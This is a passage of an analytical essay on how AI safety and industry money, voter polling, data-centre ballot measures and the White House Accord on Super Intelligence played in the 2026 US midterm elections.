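But a Democratic primary can't show whether AI safety has support in both parties. The general election looked like a better test because Public First had backed candidates from both.

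### The November results by party

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won seats, according to Bloomberg. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 winners out of 48 and two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted, but most of its candidates ran for seats their party was almost certain to hold.

Gage lists the better-known results for both networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Politico's report on the election by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, confirms several of them and adds one for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office adds one for Jesse Jackson Jr. The table leaves out most of the safe seats.

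| Network | Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener, Valerie Foushee | Alex Bores (primary) |
| Public First | Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Leading the Future | Democrats | Jared Moskowitz | Jesse Jackson Jr. (primary) |
| Leading the Future | Republicans | Mostly in safe seats | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

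Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Republicans in close races lost whether or not they wanted AI regulated. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. A Republican strategist could still easily read Public First's results as a warning to stay away from AI safety.

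In Florida's 25th district, Public First, a safety group, backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Leading the Future, an industry group, had spent more than $300,000 during the primaries to help his Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Party seems to have mattered much more than either group's opinion of AI.

The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the swing to causes that have little to do with AI: the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its biggest races.

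A swing this large can hide whether taking up AI safety helped or hurt a candidate. Suppose a Republican takes up the issue in a district that normally gives the party 53% of the vote, and gains two points from it. If the national mood lowers every Republican's share by eight points, the candidate still loses with 47%, and the safety group records a defeat even though its issue helped. To detect the two-point gain, researchers would have to compare the candidate with similar Republicans in similar districts, and Public First backed too few Republicans in close races for that to work.

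The timing of the spending is another difficulty. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in Alabama and $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) shows that it spent both sums in the primaries. By November, other groups were paying for most of the advertising.

Primaries are a slightly fairer test, because all the candidates belong to the same party. According to the article on Rep. Lieu's office website, by July every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won. Republican voters evidently didn't rule out a Republican for having a safety group's help. But Public First, like other single-issue groups, may have chosen candidates who were going to win anyway.

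Two of the Democratic winners are also awkward for advocates of separation. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, which are about catastrophic risk. Manny Rutinel was a sponsor of Colorado's discrimination law, which Trump used to justify his order. Public First, the largest safety-funded network, helped Rutinel get to Congress by spending $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. That may have been good politics in a Democratic year, but it helps opponents argue that AI safety and AI ethics are one cause.

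Candidates who won with Leading the Future's support did not always agree with it either. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Other groups dropped the attempt to help both parties. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that draws on technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by a former aide to Kamala Harris, mainly attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the industry. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance said that most Americans disagreed with Republican leaders on AI, and urged Democrats to act "boldly" on that disagreement.

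Gage reports that every candidate the two groups targeted lost. She counts 11 targets, but Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so there were ten people. Nine were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the national swing against Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, lost to another Democrat. Some Democrats had complained that attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

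### How much AI mattered to voters

Both sides could cite a poll that supported their position. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* and others reported. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

Yet fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Voters polled by Gallup ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Blaze Media (2026), a conservative outlet, says that almost 40% of voters in exit polls named the economy as their main concern and nearly a third named the state of democracy.

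These results conflict less than they appear to because the questions were different. NBC's question let people call any number of issues a major factor. A voter could choose the economy as the top issue and still call AI a major factor, so AI could score high on NBC's question and low on the other.

The 56% therefore shows that AI was on many voters' minds, but not that it changed their votes. Those who called it a major factor were more likely to favour the Democrat, at least in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, whose results Cato examined. AI may have persuaded some of them. People who had already decided to vote against Republicans may also have added AI to their complaints when a pollster mentioned it. An exit poll can't establish whether the concern about AI or the choice of candidate came first.

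Cato and Blaze both have reasons to play down AI. Cato opposes most regulation, and Blaze relied partly on Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy official who now runs a technology trade group. He found that Democrats running for governor did better if they hadn't supported bans on data centres. That comparison is flawed because candidates in difficult states may have avoided the subject or embraced it for local reasons. But the rankings come from independent pollsters and agree with each other, so the claim that AI decided the election is probably wrong.

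It is also unclear whether voters now trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI. Neither party had a clear lead in Navigator Research's poll before the election. The exit-poll figures measure how worried voters were, not which party they thought would handle AI better. A party can win an election when voters are angry at AI companies without convincing them that it knows how to regulate those companies.

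### Data centres, jobs or catastrophe

NBC asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so its 56% includes both people thinking about electricity bills and people thinking about extinction. Other evidence suggests that many more were thinking about electricity bills.

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Cato, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged in severity from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. Because people voted directly on the question, the results are stronger evidence of what they wanted than an exit poll.

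Campaign advertising reflected the same anger. ynet reports that no Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in the 2026 campaign. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats attacked technology or data centres in advertisements in more than 130 federal and governors' races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres part of his campaign and won a Senate seat, although the crypto industry had spent more than $64 million trying to defeat him.

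Senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to Leading the Future had spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on Graham, depending on the source. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and also campaigned on protecting children online and banning phones in schools.

Progressive Democrats talked constantly about jobs, and the year's polls showed widespread concern about automation. But we can't tell how many votes the issue changed, because no ballot measure or exit-poll question isolated it.

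Jon Ossoff raised catastrophic risk on election night, when he had just held his Senate seat in Georgia. He said that technology executives were building bunkers while warning that their own products might cause human extinction, but he used the danger to make a point about billionaires. According to ynet, the safety side succeeded by turning the abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and, above all, data centres. If that is right, the movement won attention by talking about issues other than catastrophic risk, which is what Leicht worried would happen if it joined the larger argument.

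A vote against a data centre doesn't require anyone to test an AI model. A company that can't build in Ohio may build elsewhere. Cato cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A legislator who won by opposing a local building project has no obvious duty to support rules on biological weapons, though she may well be willing to listen.

The part of AE Studio's security pitch about staying ahead of China also seems to have had little appeal to voters in the 2026 election. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, told Politico that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." She was referring to an argument for building AI quickly, and voters might respond differently to an argument for protecting hospitals from hackers.

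### Did the incidents of 2026 move Republicans?

The incidents probably influenced officials more than any change of wording did. Renaming the testing centre in 2025 brought it no extra money. Republicans became noticeably more willing to act a year later, after AI models had proved capable of serious cyberattacks, and Obernolte cited loss of control the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

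The House science committee's unanimous vote on the centre and Trump's executive order on AI security both came in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, so neither can have been a response to it. They may have been responses to what that spring's models could do.

The clearest change came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

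The accord has less legal force than the Biden order that Trump revoked, but it includes outside auditors, which safety and ethics researchers both demand. Trump's signature on it matters as a party cue because, until then, a Republican senator who wanted independent checks on AI companies had no statement from the president to cite.

Trump's allies kept attacking the people who had been asking for such checks. In mid-October, Curi described their "new front" against Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism. The administration was accepting some of the movement's ideas while treating the movement as an enemy. This should discourage safety groups that want the White House to like them, but it may not bother those that care only about the policy.

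The accord is only moderate evidence that the incidents changed minds. A president gives up very little in a voluntary accord, and by late September the president had other reasons to want one. The election was five weeks away, data centres were unpopular, and some of the companies' own leaders were asking for more caution. Any of these could have led to the accord.

Evidence about Republican voters is even weaker, since large majorities of them already supported testing. The summer's dial tests suggest that the Hugging Face attack is persuasive once people know about it, but that many people hadn't heard of it in August.

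After the election, some Republicans argued for going further because they had lost. Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged the party to write Trump's accord into law so that it could win the issue by 2028 (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer, 2026). His article treats AI safety as an issue Republicans should compete for, which is very different from Vance's opening line in Paris.

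One opinion article isn't a party's position, and a law based on the accord could be weak. Congress would have to decide who may audit a company, what the auditors must look for, and what happens when a company fails. The industry would almost certainly ask for preemption in return. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has reminded advocates that regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate and told them to build "a broad coalition for action". He has an interest in saying so, because a high threshold helps groups that want to stop or weaken a bill, but he is right about the number. The Republican senators whose votes a bill needs might find it easier to support one based on Trump's own accord than one written by a Democrat, and Trump would have trouble explaining a veto.
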